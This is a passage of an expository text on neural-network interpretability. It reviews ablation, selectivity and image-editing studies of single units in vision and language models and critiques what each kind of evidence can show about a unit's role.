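Units with mixed responses may matter less to a network's performance. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the labelling method MILAN, reports that silencing units whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words, such as one for dog faces and cupcakes, hurt performance substantially less than silencing random units. But MILAN's descriptions are often inaccurate, so some of those units may not have had mixed responses.

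### How training affects a network's reliance on single units

Whether single units matter depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, which silenced a random half of the units there at each training step. Overall accuracy was 2% lower than without dropout. Ablating any one unit in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer units matched a labelled concept. The preceding layer became more sensitive to ablation, as if the specialised units had moved there.

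A unit can also be important to a network without carrying meaning. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which gave the networks nothing general to learn, so they could only memorise the answers. As the researchers silenced more units, these networks lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained with correct labels, so their units mattered more.

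Ablation cannot show whether a network needed selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that it tests only a network trained with the unit in place. They therefore used a training penalty to raise or lower class selectivity across the whole network. Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions of the images, while those with higher selectivity were more robust to adversarial attacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training images. A unit might therefore help the network learn early on but be unnecessary by the end of training.

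### Accuracy when a unit is active

Mu and Andreas used their formulas to study the connection between units and answers in two other ways. In one test, they measured their ResNet-18's accuracy on the inputs that strongly activated each unit. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31, and the correlation was stronger with longer formulas.

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units. More importantly, Mu and Andreas did not change the network, so the result does not show that well-described units make the network more accurate. Some images may be easier than others. A clear photograph of a pool table is easy to classify, and a unit that responds to pool tables is easy to match with a label. The correlation would then appear even if the later layer ignored the unit.

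In their language model, the correlation was −0.60. The model takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Its best-described units followed simple rules about words, such as one that was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", which is common in contradictions in the training data. Such rules are easy to express as formulas but often give the wrong answer, so a unit can be easy to describe because it has learned a poor shortcut. Mu and Andreas conclude that whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on the concepts the search can use.

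### Editing an image to change the answer

In their other test, Mu and Andreas edited an image by hand to raise or lower a unit's activation. The units were in the last layer before the classifier, so the score for each class is a weighted sum of the units' average activations plus a constant. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight for a class and a surprising formula.

One of the units that contributes most to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but it did not change the predictions of some other networks. By contrast, the recoloured swimming hole described earlier changed the prediction to "grotto" in several networks.

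Unlike a correlation, these edits show that changing the image caused the answer to change, and the formula helped to predict which change would work. But each edit also changes the activations of many other units, so the effect may not pass through the unit used to choose the edit. The swimming-hole result illustrates this problem, because the other networks do not contain that unit. Mu and Andreas interpret the agreement between networks as a sign of bias in the training data the networks share.

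We can use the weights to calculate how much of the edit's effect passes through one unit. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 for "swimming hole" and 0.1 for "grotto", and the edit lowers its average activation from 4 to 1. This reduces the lead of "swimming hole" by (0.5 − 0.1) × 3 = 1.2. If the lead fell from 4 to −2, the unit accounts for only a fifth of the change. The other units reduced the lead by 4.8, so the answer would have changed even if this unit's activation had stayed the same. Mu and Andreas do not report this calculation. They also show selected examples without a success rate, so it is unclear how often a formula leads to an edit that works.

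### Selective units and predictions of brain activity

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, studied whether units that respond to faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks resemble the regions of the human brain that respond to the same categories. They fitted a regression to predict each region's activity from the units of one layer, then repeated this without the selective units and with only those units.

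Leaving out the selective units barely reduced the accuracy of predictions of brain activity, while using only those units reduced it substantially. Two standard image sets for locating units selective for such categories also picked out very different units in the same network.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this work together with that of Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of task importance. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because Dipani and Ratan Murty removed units from a regression, not from the network, and did not measure the network's accuracy at its own task. They also refitted the regression after removing the units, so it could draw the same information from the remaining ones. An ablated classifier cannot do this because its later layers are fixed. The result is good evidence that information about faces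 is spread well beyond face-selective units, but it does not show whether the network relies on the face-selective units when it classifies an image.

### From "responds to X" to "represents X with this unit"

Hu and colleagues set out principles for what researchers may infer from evidence of this kind. They separate information that is present in a network from information that later computations use. They also separate showing that a component affects the answer from showing what job it does. Ablating the "snow" unit can show that it affects the answer "ski resort". To claim that its job is to represent snow, a researcher has to work out what else should happen if that is true, and what should happen if the unit does something different. Several kinds of evidence would support the claim:

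- **Changing only the snow changes the unit.** Editing snow out of a photograph should lower the unit's activation, and editing out the skiers or the trees should not. Photographs with other white surfaces should leave the unit inactive.
- **Silencing the unit harms the right answers.** The damage should fall on images in which snow matters, and it should exceed the damage from comparable units. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio-language models, compares each set of neurons with random sets of the same size in every layer, and with sets that are similarly active.
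- **Activating the unit has the opposite effect.** Raising its activation where there is no snow should move the answer towards classes with snow.
- **The effect of snow passes through the unit.** A researcher can add snow to an image while holding the unit at its earlier value. If the answer then changes much less than it otherwise would, the unit carries much of the effect. Holding the unit at a value from a different image is a form of patching.

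Bau and colleagues came closest to the silencing and activating tests in a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. Silencing the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures and left the buildings intact. Forcing 20 "door" units to a high activation added doors to walls, especially where there had been a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. These results are more direct evidence than a fall in accuracy because the concept itself appears or disappears in the output. However, a generator makes objects instead of recognising them, so the results may not hold for a classifier.

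The door experiment also shows that the units' effect depends on the rest of the network, since the same activations produced a door in one place and nothing in another. Removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels, so other units must also help to produce trees. When a concept depends on many units, the evidence supports a claim about a group of units or a direction, but "the network represents trees with this unit" is too strong.
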